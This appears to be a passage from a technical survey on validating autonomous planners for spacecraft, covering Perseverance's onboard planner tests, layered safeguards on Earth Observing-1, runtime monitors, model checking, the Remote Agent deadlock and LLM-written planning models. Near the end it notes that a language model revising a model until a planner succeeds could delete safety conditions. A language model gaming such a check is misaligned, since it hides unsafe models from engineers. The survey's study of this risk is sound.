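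The Remote Agent's testers could never show that its planner would always find a plan in time. Perseverance's planner always finishes, but its schedule may lack an activity that could have fitted. Testers can therefore worry less about convergence and focus more on which activities the planner leaves out. This is a good tradeoff because when an activity is missing, the mission usually loses an observation and the rover isn't endangered.

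The effort of testing influenced other choices too. The planner may not schedule new activities to start within a short period after each search begins, because the search might still be running when they are due. The team built a model that predicted the length of each search, so that this period could be shorter when the search was likely to be quick. But they decided the gain did not justify the extra software and testing, and kept the period fixed.

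#### Revising the schedule

A separate program, the plan controller, carries out the schedule. It runs about once a second and can start an activity a little early or late without a new search. If it has to delay an activity too long, it cancels the activity and the planner runs again. The planner also runs when the rover wakes, when an activity fails, when one ends much earlier or later than expected, and at regular intervals.

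*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that Perseverance revises its schedule an average of 16 times a day. Reich and Chien earlier reported a range of 5 to 55 planning runs per Martian day.

The simple search therefore makes each run predictable, but not the whole day's schedule. Each run depends on the battery charge, temperatures and unfinished activities at that moment, so small differences early in the day can lead to quite different schedules by the evening. Testers could not try every possible day, any more than the Remote Agent's testers could.

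### Testing the planner on past Martian days

Development began in 2016 and the test campaign in October 2021, eight months after the landing. The project had aimed to begin using the planner 90 days after landing. It missed that date by more than two years, but the delay helped the testers because they could work with records of what the rover had actually done.

*In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines) describes how the team adapted plans from the rover's 100th to 600th Martian days so that the new planner could run them in simulation. The original plans supplied realistic mixtures of driving, pictures and sampling. Recorded temperatures, battery charge and activity lengths also helped make the simulations realistic. For the fast driving between days 385 and 410, the team also compared how far the rover would have driven under the planner and under the old timetable.

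With these records, the team dropped its plan for formal Monte Carlo testing, which would have run the planner under many randomly varied conditions. Reich and Chien note that this testing would have been critical if the planner had been in use at landing.

The 500 past Martian days used as tests covered only about three quarters of a Martian year, so they did not include every season. The operators had also written the plans for those days around fixed timetables, so the plans could not show how people would use the planner's new options. The team therefore treated these days as secondary evidence and relied mainly on tests of one function at a time.

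#### Predicting the right answer

Because the simple search could not rearrange its choices freely, the testers could judge some of these tests directly from the priority list. The planner considers only a limited number of activities at once, and one test checked that an activity that could no longer run did not count toward that limit. The testers set the limit to 10 and supplied 20 activities, including one whose window had already passed. If the planner had counted that activity, the first schedule could not have included the eleventh activity in order of priority. The eleventh activity appeared, so the planner passed.

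Other tests covered dependencies between activities. In one, activity C could run only if A succeeded and B finished. The tester made A fail, and the planner correctly dropped C. Activity D still ran, because its rule required that C had finished or had not been scheduled. Activity E depended on D in the same way, so it ran too. If D and E had each required the earlier activity to finish, A's failure would have removed C, D and E from the day's plan.

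Another test covered a rule that the software is required to follow but that operators could easily misread. If a dependency refers to an activity that is in neither the current plan nor the last two, the software treats the condition as false, even if the condition is that the activity must *not* be scheduled. If an operator mistypes the activity's number in such a condition and no activity in those plans has that number, the dependent activity doesn't run, though the operator might expect it to because the missing activity isn't scheduled.

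#### What the tests found

For the first release, Parjan and Gaines report 32 groups of tests covering 154 requirements. The tests found 57 anomalies, and the team resolved each one by correcting the software or adopting a workaround, such as a new rule for operators. Reich and Chien later counted 182 test cases and 59 problem reports.

Several critical anomalies involved heating. Motors and instruments must be warm before use, and the time this takes depends on when heating starts. Two activities may share one period of heating, and a different unit takes over the heaters if heating continues while the rover sleeps. If the planner interrupts a warm-up, nobody can be sure how far the heat has spread. The simple search did not remove these complications, so a team that simplifies its planner can still expect serious faults where the planner interacts with the rest of the machine.

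The team did most of its testing on workstations, where the full flight software ran several times faster than real time. The team used a testbed with real flight computers when timing or heating mattered, and a nearly identical rover on Earth for tests with moving parts.

### First use and the second release

Between May and July 2023, the planner controlled Perseverance in three trials on Mars. The first lasted about half an hour and used dummy activities that moved nothing. The second added radio sessions, sleep and heating, still with dummy activities. In the third, the planner ran real engineering and science activities for a whole Martian day. After a full rehearsal with the Earth rover in August, the mission began using the planner regularly on 5 October 2023.

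Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, compares the planner's first release to an accordion, because activities could shrink or stretch and start early or late, but their order stayed the same. When activities ended early, the rover slept sooner and saved the energy for later days. Keeping the order fixed gave up some of the planner's benefits, but it kept the new schedules close to ones that operators already understood.

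The second release allowed the planner to reorder activities within the operators' limits and to add optional ones if time and energy allowed. Parjan and Gaines had expected it in spring 2024, and by March 2025 Waldram was describing its results in use. Even then, the mission left several finished functions switched off, which is probably the easiest way to avoid validating them. One would have extended activities until time or energy ran out, and another would have chosen between versions of an activity that used fewer or more resources. Waldram explains that the functions' value to the mission did not justify the effort they required, including testing.

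#### Benefits and faults in use

Gaines credits the planner with adding nearly 800 metres of driving in its first year, including 75 metres on a single drive. By late January 2025, the rover had driven 13 kilometres under the planner, so the gain was useful but modest. Basing the heating on actual temperatures also improved measurements by SHERLOC, which studies the chemistry of rocks.

Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, reports that the planner had run 384 plans over 656 Martian days by 25 September 2025. In an informal analysis of more than 300 of those days, 96 percent of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7 percent to the activities that operators had directly requested. The high success rate also suggests that predictions made on the ground are still too cautious. Waldram says the power model is too cautious as well, predicting a lower battery charge than the rover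 has, so some of the saved energy is still wasted.

All these figures come from the team that built and operates the planner. The distance gained is also an estimate, because nobody can drive the same route on the same day under the old timetable. The record of faults is fairly detailed. In the first year, Gaines counted five incident reports involving flaws in the planner's software, two of which led to a lost activity. Waldram counted 25 reports for the whole new system, including its tools on the ground, and none of the problems forced the mission to return to fixed timetables.

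In one odd case, the planner kept the rover's computer awake so that the battery, which charges while the rover sleeps, would not exceed a charge limit of 99.999 percent. The rover can already get rid of excess energy through resistors, which would have drained the battery less than staying awake did. The planner stayed within its limit, but the limit did not reflect what the operators wanted. Tests against the written limit would not reveal this validation problem.

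### Putting safeguards in layers

Perseverance's planner starts command sequences, as the old timetable did, instead of operating motors or instruments directly. The existing software checks these sequences. The program that handles sleep requests from Earth also handles the planner's, and makes sure that sleep will not interrupt a radio session. The planner cannot change the radio sessions. Fault monitors for power, battery charge and temperature, originally there to catch human mistakes, also catch the planner's mistakes.

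NASA had used a similar design on Earth Observing-1, a satellite that photographed the Earth. Its software agent could find signs of events such as volcanic eruptions in the satellite's pictures and schedule more pictures of the same place. It made its first autonomous science observation in January 2004. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) describes three layers of software. A planner scheduled activities over tens of minutes or longer. An executive turned them into commands and reacted within seconds. The satellite's original flight software rejected dangerous commands, carried out the rest and could put the satellite into a safe mode.

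To decide what the layers had to prevent, specialists in each part of the satellite listed the ways that commands the agent could issue might cause harm. For each hazard, they proposed safeguards in the operating procedures and in each layer of software. Chien, Cichy and colleagues report in *Validating the Autonomous Science Agent* that the team implemented every safeguard that took a reasonable effort. The table shows their analysis of two hazards.

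| Where the safeguard is | Instrument overheats because it stays on too long | Instrument is exposed to the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operating procedures | Check that a command to switch off follows each command to switch on within the time limit | Check the satellite's orientation whenever the covers are open |
| Planner | Schedule switching on and off as a pair within the limit | Schedule turns only when the covers are closed |
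| Executive | Measure the time and switch the instrument off if it exceeds the limit | Refuse to start a turn if the covers are open |
| Flight software | Shut the instrument down if it stays on too long | Enter safe mode if the covers are open and the satellite points near the Sun |

The Hyperion camera, for example, could stay on for at most 19 minutes. If the planner scheduled 25 minutes by mistake, the executive should switch the camera off, and if the executive failed too, the flight software should do it. The team did not want to depend on the flight software, because they knew it would not catch every dangerous situation.

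#### Whether the layers were independent

Four safeguards are much less useful if one mistake can defeat several of them. On Earth Observing-1, a program generated some of the executive's checks from the planner's model. These checks were consistent with the model and caught cases where the satellite's state had changed since the planner made its schedule. But, like the Remote Agent's converted checks, they could not catch an error in the model itself.

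An example printed in both papers illustrates the risk. According to the text and a code comment, Hyperion's cover must be open for a calibration, but the planner's constraint and the generated check both require the value "closed". The mismatch may be a quirk in how the satellite labelled the cover's state, or only a mistake in the example. Either way, the executive's check could not have revealed it.

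For testing on the ground, the team therefore wrote a separate safety monitor that used neither the planner's model nor the executive's. It read the commands the agent issued and checked whether they broke any safety or operating rule. The team treated any violation as a high-priority defect. The monitor could expose a wrong constraint in the models, but its rules came from the same reviews that had shaped the models, so a hazard the specialists had overlooked would be missing from both.

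#### Testing the satellite's agent

The team had little time or money for testing, so it concentrated on safety. It could tolerate missing a picture but not damaging the satellite. Because of the layers, the team could reasonably accept less evidence that the agent always did something useful.

The team first had to make sure the model was correct. The satellite had been operating for about three years, so they gave the planner old image requests and compared its commands with the ones people had sent. If two commands appeared in a different order, the modellers might have missed a constraint.

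Cichy and colleagues calculated that testing every combination of 36 parameters, with only two values each, would require more than 68 billion cases, each taking a few hours. For the main tests, they instead varied an ordinary week of operations. Some tests changed the goals or starting state, and others changed how activities turned out or introduced unexpected events while the agent was running. During the first six months, the automated tests covered more than six simulated years.

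Before each new version could fly, it had to run without an identified failure for one simulated year on ordinary workstations, one month on computers with the flight operating system, and one week on the flight testbeds. The most realistic equipment had the shortest test because it could not run faster than real time. This is a weakness, since many timing faults appear only on the real processor and operating system. The deadlock that stopped the Remote Agent's executive was one such fault.

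The team also gave the agent control in steps. Chien and colleagues planned to run the executive on the satellite first with its commands blocked, so that people on the ground could inspect them. The whole agent would then run this way before it took control. They had planned to give it full control from July 2003, about six months before the first autonomous science observation.

### Handing control to a runtime monitor

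A runtime monitor is a simple component that watches a complex one in operation and switches to a safe action when a limit is reached. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a well-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify, a simpler fallback controller that engineers can verify thoroughly, and a switch that sets which one controls the vehicle.

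The standards body ASTM International adopted this idea for unmanned aircraft in standard F3269, first published in 2017, and extended it to aircraft in general in 2021. The standard describes how a monitor and recovery functions can keep an aircraft within safe bounds when one of its functions is too complex for the usual methods of assurance. The monitor and recovery functions still need strong assurance.

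In 2014, the US Air Force began equipping F-16 fighters with a similar system, automatic ground-collision avoidance. The software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre itself and then returns control to the pilot. Here the complex controller is a person, who may be disoriented or unconscious.

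#### The switching rule

A monitor has to switch while the fallback can still recover the vehicle. At each check, it follows these steps:

1. Read the vehicle's current state from the sensors.
2. Work out which states the vehicle could reach before the next check, whatever the complex controller commands.
3. Determine whether the fallback could still keep the vehicle safe from all of those states.
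4. If it could, leave the complex controller in charge. If it could not, switch to the fallback now.
5. Return control only when the vehicle is well inside the safe region, so that control doesn't pass back and forth.

An invented example shows how this works for an aircraft descending over flat ground. Suppose its rate of descent, v, stays constant until the fallback begins to pull up, and the pull-up then reduces it at a constant rate, a. The monitor checks the height every T seconds, the fallback takes d seconds to respond, and engineers want to keep a margin of b metres. The monitor should switch when the height h satisfies

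h < vT + vd + v²/2a + b

The first three terms on the right are the height lost before the next check, while the fallback responds, and during the pull-up. The fourth is the margin. With v = 60 metres per second, T = 0.1 seconds, d = 0.5 seconds, a = 20 metres per second squared and b = 30 metres, they come to 6 + 30 + 90 + 30, or 156 metres. If the aircraft is at 156 metres at one check, it will be at 150 at the next. The fallback then uses 120 metres to recover and clears the ground by 30.

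This calculation doesn't involve the complex controller, so engineers don't have to know why it let the aircraft descend. For this hazard, they have to validate the sensors, the switch, the fallback and the figures in the formula, and make sure that the complex controller can't disable the monitor or bypass the switch. They still have to test the complex controller for usefulness, because an aircraft that constantly relies on its fallback will complete few missions.

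#### How monitors fail

A monitor can switch to the fallback too late if one of its figures is wrong. Suppose engineers keep the limit of 156 metres, but other software slows the monitor down to one check per second. The aircraft passes a check at 157 metres and is at 97 metres by the next one. The fallback needs 120 metres, so the aircraft crashes even though the fallback switches on correctly. An aircraft heavier than the engineers assumed may pull up more slowly and crash too.

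Wider margins help to prevent this but cause false alarms. With a margin of 200 metres instead of 30, the monitor would take over at 326 metres and interrupt much deliberate low flying. People then tend to switch the system off or stop trusting it. An unnecessary manoeuvre can also be dangerous, for example if another aircraft is just above. The designers of the F-16 system therefore ranked avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way above preventing collisions, so the system waits until almost the last moment to take over.

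Some situations have no safe fallback. A rover can usually stop and wait, and a satellite can turn its solar panels towards the Sun, but a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. An aircraft in a narrow valley may be unable to climb over the slope ahead, and a spacecraft cannot pause the engine burn that puts it into orbit. In such cases, either the monitor has to act earlier, before the vehicle enters the valley or begins the burn, or engineers have to validate the complex controller to a higher standard.

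A monitor also protects only against the hazards its designers listed. Perseverance tended to stay awake to avoid charging its battery. This wasted energy but broke no safety limit, so no safety monitor would have stopped it.

The hardest failure to notice occurs when the monitor relies on the same wrong information as the system it watches. Suppose the autopilot and the monitor in the example share an altimeter that reads 100 metres too high. The autopilot descends too far, and the monitor doesn't switch until the true height is below 56 metres, less than half of what the fallback needs, even though all the software works as designed. A second altimeter of a different type would reveal this error, but it would not reveal that a radio mast was missing from a terrain map both systems used, because an altimeter only measures the height above the ground directly below.

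## Checking the model and the execution code by formal analysis

Formal analysis can find a bad plan before execution, whereas a runtime monitor acts only once the plan is under way. It does this by treating a domain model or a program as a mathematical object and working out what it permits. The domain model is the obvious place to start. Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005) wrote in *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems* that experience had shown most errors were in the models.

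The main technique is model checking, an automatic search of all reachable states of a formal model for a violation of a stated property.

### How a model checker searches

Frank's slew action turns the spacecraft from one named direction to another. Suppose the modeller forgets its condition on the sun angle, and the engineers want to check that the camera never points within 45 degrees of the Sun. To keep the example small, the spacecraft can point only at the Earth, the Moon or the Sun, at sun angles of 90, 70 and 0 degrees respectively, and the camera points in the same direction as the spacecraft. The processor and radio are always on. The battery starts with 4 units and is never recharged.

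1. Somebody translates the model into the checker's language. A state is a direction and a battery charge, such as (Earth, 4). The only move is a turn, which needs at least 2 units and uses 2.
2. An engineer states the property: in every state, the sun angle is at least 45 degrees.
3. The checker starts at (Earth, 4) and finds that the property holds there.
4. It applies every permitted move. A turn can lead to (Moon, 2) or (Sun, 2), and the checker records both so that it never examines a state twice.
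5. It tests the new states. At (Sun, 2) the sun angle is 0, so the property fails and the search stops.
6. It returns the sequence that led there: start by pointing at the Earth with 4 units, then turn to the Sun.

This sequence is a counterexample that shows the modeller which action is faulty. Once they restore the condition, the checker can go from (Earth, 4) only to (Moon, 2), and from there only to (Earth, 0), where the battery is empty. It has then visited all 3 reachable states, out of 15 combinations of direction and charge, and the property holds in each. A tester who tried only a turn to the Moon would have seen no difference between the versions with and without the condition.

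The result covers only what the model's states record. In this model, a turn is a single transition between states, so a turn from the Earth to the Moon that swept the camera across the Sun would pass the check. To detect this, the modeller has to add a state for the turn, with the smallest sun angle reached during the turn.

Engineers usually write properties in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G p means that p holds in every state of a sequence, and F p means that it holds in at least one. The sun property is G(sun angle ≥ 45). A rule that every picture eventually reaches the ground would be G(picture taken → F picture received).

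The model checker Spin visits states one at a time, while a symbolic checker such as SMV handles whole sets of states using logical conditions that describe them. For example, "battery below 2" covers every state with a battery level below 2, whatever the direction. Pecheur explains that this makes much larger models manageable, but not all of them, because the conditions themselves can become too large.

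### Checking a single plan

A plan validator checks only whether one particular plan obeys the model. The best-known validator is VAL, by Howey and Long, which checks plans written in PDDL. Cesta, Finzi and colleagues (2010) report in *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* that the International Planning Competitions had used VAL since 2002.

In outline, a validator starts from the initial state and takes the plan's actions in order. It checks that each action's conditions hold, applies its effects, and checks at the end that the goals are true. A simple plan of ten actions needs ten such steps, however many states the model has.

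Suppose the plan is to turn from the Earth to the Sun and then to the Moon. A validator using the faulty slew model accepts this plan because the plan satisfies that model, but with the correct model it rejects the first turn. Like the Remote Agent's converted checks, a validator can't reveal a missing rule unless somebody supplies separate requirements.

NASA researchers wrote a language called Aver for stating such requirements. In the workshop's proceedings, Bedrax-Weiss, Frank and colleagues describe trying it on a model of a network that moves petroleum between tanks. One pipe connected tank 1 to tank 2, and another connected tank 1 to tank 3. A batch had to get from tank 3 to tank 2, so before seeing any plan, the researchers wrote a test requiring it to pass through the pipe between tanks 3 and 1. The test failed because the planner had moved the batch from tank 3 directly into the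 other pipe, which isn't connected to that tank. The model allowed this move because it lacked a constraint tying pipes to their tanks. Someone reading the plan might also have caught the error, but only by checking that move against the map of the network.

### Model checking applied to planners

Before the flight, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center tried model checking on the language of the Remote Agent's planner. They translated a model by hand for three checkers, SMV, Spin and Murphi, and found several flaws that testing had missed. SMV took 0.05 seconds, while the other two took about 30 seconds. Pecheur partly attributes the difference to the loose constraints in planning models, which allow many states to follow from any one state. SMV can describe all of these states with a short condition.

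This was a modest experiment. The model described a small robot instead of Deep Space 1, and the translation ignored time, although the planner's output consists entirely of timelines. Cesta and colleagues seem to overstate the result when they list the Remote Agent's planning model among those validated by model checking. They describe a later attempt to include time as a preliminary step that nobody had fully explored.

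Livingstone, the Remote Agent's diagnosis program, was better suited to the method. Its models give each component a finite set of modes and reduce sensor readings to values such as high, medium and low, so they need little further simplification. Ames and Carnegie Mellon University built a program that translates the models for SMV. Engineers can write the properties to be checked, such as "if the heater is on, the temperature is high", in Livingstone's own notation.

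The translator can also generate some properties automatically. Each mode lists its outgoing transitions and their conditions, and exactly one condition should hold at every step. If two hold together, the model requires the component to be in two modes at once, so the translator produces a check that this never happens. Developers at Kennedy Space Center used the tool on a model of a plant for making rocket propellant from the Martian atmosphere. The model had a huge number of states, but all were within three transitions of the start, and SMV could process it in under a minute. SMV verified, for example, that the plant could recover from failures. Pecheur adds that a sound model doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis, because the sensors may not supply enough information to identify the fault.

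#### Searching for undesirable plans

In *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners*, Smith, Holzmann and colleagues (2005) used Spin to look for plans that a model allows but its designers would not want. A follow-up by Havelund, Groce and colleagues, *Automated Testing of Planning Models*, automated the translation of models for Spin with a tool called Map. Testers had typically inspected about a hundred plans by hand, and the team wanted the checker to examine billions.

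Their small example is a rover that drills a hole, stores the results in a buffer and transmits them. To make Spin produce a plan, the user claims that no sequence ends in a transmission, and Spin disproves the claim by returning a sequence that does. In the first plan, the rover transmitted before drilling, because the model did not require the buffer to be full. After the researchers added that requirement, Spin found no plan.

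The battery was the cause. It started with 75 units and gained 25 from charging, but drilling used 70 and transmitting used 30. This would leave the battery empty, and the model required a reserve of 10. After the researchers raised the starting charge to 85 and the capacity to match, Spin returned a sensible plan. It then confirmed that no plan transmits before drilling. The order of these checks matters because a model that permits no transmission at all would also have passed the second check.

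The team then applied Map to the planning model of Earth Observing-1, the satellite whose agent scheduled its own follow-up pictures. The model had more than 100 activities and about 7,300 lines. Its designers worried that one activity might read from the data recorder while another was writing to it. Spin examined 2.5 billion states and found no such conflict. The search took 2.6 days on one processor or 8 hours on eight.

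Even this search did not cover every state, because Spin saved memory by keeping only a few bits for each state it had visited. A new state could match the bits of an old one and be skipped. Map also leaves out durations, fractional numbers and priorities. The 2005 paper had described the approach as a guarantee about possible plans, but the follow-up claimed only a high probability that unsafe plans were absent.

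#### Planners that use timelines

A checker for timelines has to keep track of time. Cesta and colleagues built such checks around MrSPOCK, a planner for the European Space Agency's Mars Express orbiter. Their translator turns each timeline into a state machine with a clock, readable by the checkers NuSMV and UPPAAL. For example, maintenance must last exactly 90 minutes, and a science operation must last 36 to 68 minutes. Another state machine monitors the constraints between timelines and moves to a failed state if the spacecraft breaks one, such as by continuing a science operation after leaving the low part of its orbit.

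They suggest checking, for example, that every science operation eventually leads to a transmission. On its own, the state machine printed in the paper would fail this check because it lets the spacecraft point at the Earth indefinitely without transmitting, so something else must make it transmit. Several of the mission's rules were in MrSPOCK's search program instead of its domain model, including one that spaces maintenance periods two to five orbits apart. Checking the model can't cover those rules, so the team also designed a way to translate each finished plan and check the result.

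PDVer, by Raimondi and colleagues, uses an ordinary planner in place of a model checker. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, explain that PDVer tests how each elementary condition in a property affects whether the property holds. For example, if a rule lets a spacecraft turn only when the Sun is far enough away and the radio link is up, PDVer would test the two conditions separately. Shrinah and Eder object that both PDVer and model checkers ignore the goal that the planner would normally be planning for.

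### Violations that no planner would produce

A model checker reports any sequence of actions that breaks the property, even one that achieves no goal. Shrinah and Eder illustrate this with a standard test problem in which a diver must photograph a place in an underwater cave and return to the surface. Each swim and each photograph uses a tank of air. When they used Spin to check whether the diver can run out of air, it returned a sequence in which the diver enters with one tank, swims to the first location and drowns. A planner would never produce this sequence, because its goal requires the photograph and the return.

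Such reports waste time, and a modeller who tries to eliminate them may add constraints that block useful plans or introduce real faults. Havelund and colleagues had already warned that planning models contain many dead ends, and that a property of all sequences should apply only to those that reach a meaningful goal.

The solution that Shrinah and Eder propose is to include the goal in the check. If p is the safety property and g the goal, the checker receives the property

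¬(F ¬p ∧ F g)

which states that no sequence both breaks p and reaches g. This is equivalent to F g → G p, so if the checker finds no counterexample, every sequence that reaches the goal is safe throughout. They also block all moves once the goal is true. Without this, Spin returned a sequence in which the diver completed the mission, went back into the water and drowned. With both changes, an exhaustive search found no violation.

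In the slew example, the result of the check depends on the goal and the starting state. Suppose the sun condition is missing again and the goal is to point at the Moon. With 4 units in the battery, the spacecraft can turn from the Earth to the Sun and then to the Moon, so the check correctly reports a violation. With 2 units it can make only one turn, so every plan that reaches the Moon must go there directly, and the check passes. The fault is still in the model and can cause a violation once the battery has enough charge for two turns.

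Shrinah and Eder accept that each result covers only one starting state and one goal, but expect that many applications have few enough goals to check them all. Checking every goal is harder for a spacecraft that replans after each failure. The method also assumes that the planner never adds actions the goal doesn't need. It seems best to run the ordinary check first and then use the goal to decide which of the reported unsafe sequences are urgent, since a sequence that serves no present goal may serve a later one.

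One of their examples, from the 2005 search, is less clear-cut than they suggest. The model had a buffer for four blocks of data, and the goal was to schedule five activities that each produced a block. Spin found a plan that emptied the buffer before it held any data, which left room for only four of the activities. Shrinah and Eder dismiss the plan because a sound planner would reject it for missing the goal. This is true of a planner that must meet every goal, but Perseverance's planner leaves out activities that don't fit. For a planner like that, Spin's plan would be a useful warning.

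Including the goal can make the search longer or shorter. In tests on artificial models, Spin examined more states when a violation came before the goal, because it could not stop until it had also found a way to the goal. When there was no violation, it examined fewer states, because it did not search past the goal.

### The deadlock in the Remote Agent's executive

The one serious in-flight fault in the Remote Agent itself was in its executive, so a perfect domain model would not have prevented it. The executive ran several tasks at the same time, and some of its errors appeared only when the tasks' steps happened in a particular order.

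Testing rarely exposes errors that depend on the order in which concurrent tasks execute their steps. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Each test run tries only one of these, and the tester doesn't choose which. A model checker can cover them all with much less work because many orders lead to the same state. If the state depends only on how far each task has got, the checker has to visit only 11 × 11 = 121 states.

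#### The analysis before the flight

In April and May 1997, a group at Ames used Spin to check the executive's core services, as Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. A task that needed the camera on had to lock that condition in a table, so that no other task could switch the camera off. A background program called the daemon slept until something changed in the table or on the spacecraft, and then compared the two. If a locked condition no longer held, the tasks relying on it had to stop.

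The group reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a model of 500 lines and stated two properties. The first was that a task releases all its locks before it ends. The second was that when a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it stops. Spin's searches typically took from half a second to 20 seconds and visited up to 200,000 states. They revealed five errors. One broke the first property, three broke the second, and the fifth only made some code run twice. The programmers thought that they would probably not have found these errors otherwise.

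One of the errors was in how the daemon went to sleep. After comparing the table with the spacecraft and finding no problem, it checked a counter and went to sleep if nothing had changed in the meantime. If a change arrived between the check and the sleep, the daemon missed the signal and stayed asleep despite the problem. The group suggested making the check and the sleep a critical section, a stretch of code that no other task can interrupt.

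#### The failure in flight

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. It had met 70 percent of its objectives by seven the next morning, when the team saw that it had not carried out a command as expected. Its executive had stopped, but the rest of the Remote Agent and the spacecraft were working normally. *The Remote Agent Experiment* (Garret, 2012) describes the task that followed as debugging code from 60 million miles (about 96 million kilometres) away.

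The executive contained the same kind of error in a different place, this time involving two tasks that waited for each other's signals:

1. The first task looks at its counter and sees no new signal from the second.
2. Before it can go to sleep, the second task sends a signal, which raises the counter but wakes nobody.
3. The second task goes to sleep until the first one signals.
4. The first task continues from where it was and goes to sleep, waiting for the signal it has just missed.

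Neither task could wake the other, so both slept forever. This deadlock had not occurred in more than 300 hours of system tests on JPL's flight testbed, because it required a switch between tasks at exactly the wrong moment.

The team used the executive's low-level commands to gather information, then interrupted the experiment. By late Tuesday afternoon, they had found the cause. They wrote a correction, but the mission decided not to send it because it needed more testing and the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again. A new six-hour scenario on Friday achieved the remaining objectives with the faulty code still in place. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) announced the result in June, though Garret later called the experiment both a technological success and a political disaster.

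#### Finding the error again

The Ames group wanted to know whether their tools could have found the deadlock. That Friday they received the executive's code and gave themselves the weekend to find the error, knowing only that it involved communication between a planner process and an executive process.

Some members of the group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday afternoon, they gave these lines to the other members and explained how the code worked, but not what they suspected. By Sunday morning, the other members had written a small model in Java. The group's tool Java PathFinder translated the model for Spin, which reported the same deadlock that had happened in flight.

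The weekend is good evidence that a model checker can confirm a suspicion quickly, but weaker evidence that it would have found the error unaided, because Havelund and colleagues say that members of both teams noticed the resemblance to the 1997 error, which greatly narrowed the search. They say nobody had checked this code before the flight because the 1997 project was meant to evaluate the method, not to validate the Remote Agent, and because the programmers wrote the faulty part after the project had ended. Perhaps the more practical lesson is that once a check reveals an error, someone should look for the same pattern everywhere else, including in new code.

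### What limits the method

The number of states usually grows exponentially with the size of the model. Each independent on-off switch doubles it, so 40 switches give about 1.1 trillion states. Visiting them all would take more than three years at the speed of the Earth Observing-1 search on a single processor. Symbolic checkers and coarser states help, but someone has to decide which details to leave out.

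Translation also takes a lot of work. For the 1997 analysis, the group spent about 12 person-weeks building the model and one week checking it. In 1999, the simplification took only about two hours because they already knew which lines to examine. Map automates the translation for one planning language, though a person still has to rewrite any of the model's calculations that are in ordinary program code.

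Simplifying a program by hand can hide errors or create false ones. In the Java model, the counter wrapped from 2 back to 0 to keep the number of states small, so after three signals it would show its old value, as if nothing had happened. The Ames group later built a tool that replaces such counters with true-or-false conditions, such as whether two counts are equal, and uses a logic program to work out how each step changes them. The simplified program can then do everything the real one can, but it may also do things the real one can't.

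Pecheur describes model checking as a way to prove systems wrong. If it finds an error, an engineer can trace the steps that led to it and see whether the error is real. If it finds none, the system may still have errors, because a property that holds for a model with four components may fail with five.

A complete search would still not show that the model is accurate. If the slew model gives the Moon a sun angle of 70 degrees when the true angle is 40, the check passes and the camera points too close to the Sun. The property can also be wrong. If engineers mounted the camera at an angle to the axis labeled "pointing" in the model, a proof that the axis stays far enough from the Sun doesn't show that the camera does. Engineers can find either mistake only by measuring the spacecraft or asking someone who knows it.

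### Domain models from language models

When a language model writes the domain model, an engineer may not have thought through each condition, so automatic checks have more mistakes to catch. Syntax mistakes are the easiest to detect. *SPAR*, which generated 30 domain models for drones, found that the kinds of mistake depended on the language model. GPT often gave an action the wrong type of object, while DeepSeek-Chat had more trouble with the format of conditions and numbers.

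Error rates vary widely between language models. *PDDLCoder* (2026) lets a language model write PDDL and correct it over several rounds. The best model tested, DeepSeek v4 Flash, wrote PDDL that led to executable plans for 89.6 percent of problems. GLM 4.7 Flash produced PDDL without syntax errors in only 37.7 percent of cases, and Llama 4 Scout in 6.6 percent. These two often repeated the same invalid correction until they ran out of attempts. The models named in the results all have open weights, so the strongest commercial models may do better.

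Work on a related task suggests that syntax errors are becoming less of a problem. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), language models added formal statements to programs so that a verifier could check them. Syntax errors accounted for 27 percent of outcomes with GPT-4 and 1 percent with the much newer Claude Opus 4.5. But a statement with correct syntax can still be false or too weak.

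Many systems also check that a planner can solve a problem using the generated model. *CVE2AP* (2026), which writes planning models of attacks on computer systems, builds a test problem from each model and runs a planner on it. If the planner fails, the language model receives its error messages and tries again, up to three times. The program then returns the last version, whether or not it works. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a planner, but to find missing objects and incomplete starting facts in problem files.

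This check has a bias that matters for safety, because a planner succeeds just as easily when a necessary condition is missing. A language model that keeps revising until the planner succeeds can do so by deleting conditions that keep the spacecraft safe. The success rates above would not reveal this, since they measure whether plans exist or run, not whether the planning model permits dangerous ones. *CVE2AP* leaves feedback on meaning to future work.

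The problem remains when a language model also writes the tests. *UniDomain* (2025) derives planning models for robots from recorded demonstrations. A language model writes five test problems of increasing difficulty, and by default the planner must solve at least three. If the language model lacks the information that the Sun can damage the camera, neither the domain model nor the tests are likely to include that risk.

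Researchers can measure meaning more directly when they already have a correct model. The survey *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) describes a method in which a language model translates the actions of a correct model into ordinary language, then tries to rebuild the model from that description. Researchers can then compare the rebuilt model with the original. Without an original, an engineer who knows the camera has to write the sun limit as a property. A model checker can then search a generated model for violations, just as it would a handwritten one.

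## Choosing test cases and measuring what they cover

A model checker searches a simplified model, so a team also has to run the real software, but it has time to try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. The Remote Agent's testers managed about ten cases per working day. In a typical test cycle of 5.6 work-weeks, the computer runs took only 0.1, and people spent the rest updating the cases, working out why some had failed and dealing with bug reports. Because each case took so much labour, the testers needed a set of a few hundred cases that would reveal as many faults as possible.

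### Turning inputs into parameters

Testers first describe the system's input as a list of parameters and give each parameter one value per test. Smith and colleagues used twenty parameters for the Remote Agent's planner. They described a request for asteroid pictures by the number of asteroids to photograph in one session, the number of pictures of each and the exposure length. Other parameters gave the plan's start time, the spacecraft's attitude, the state of the camera and the duration of turns. Another was the seed for the planner's random choices, since a different seed could change the course of the search.

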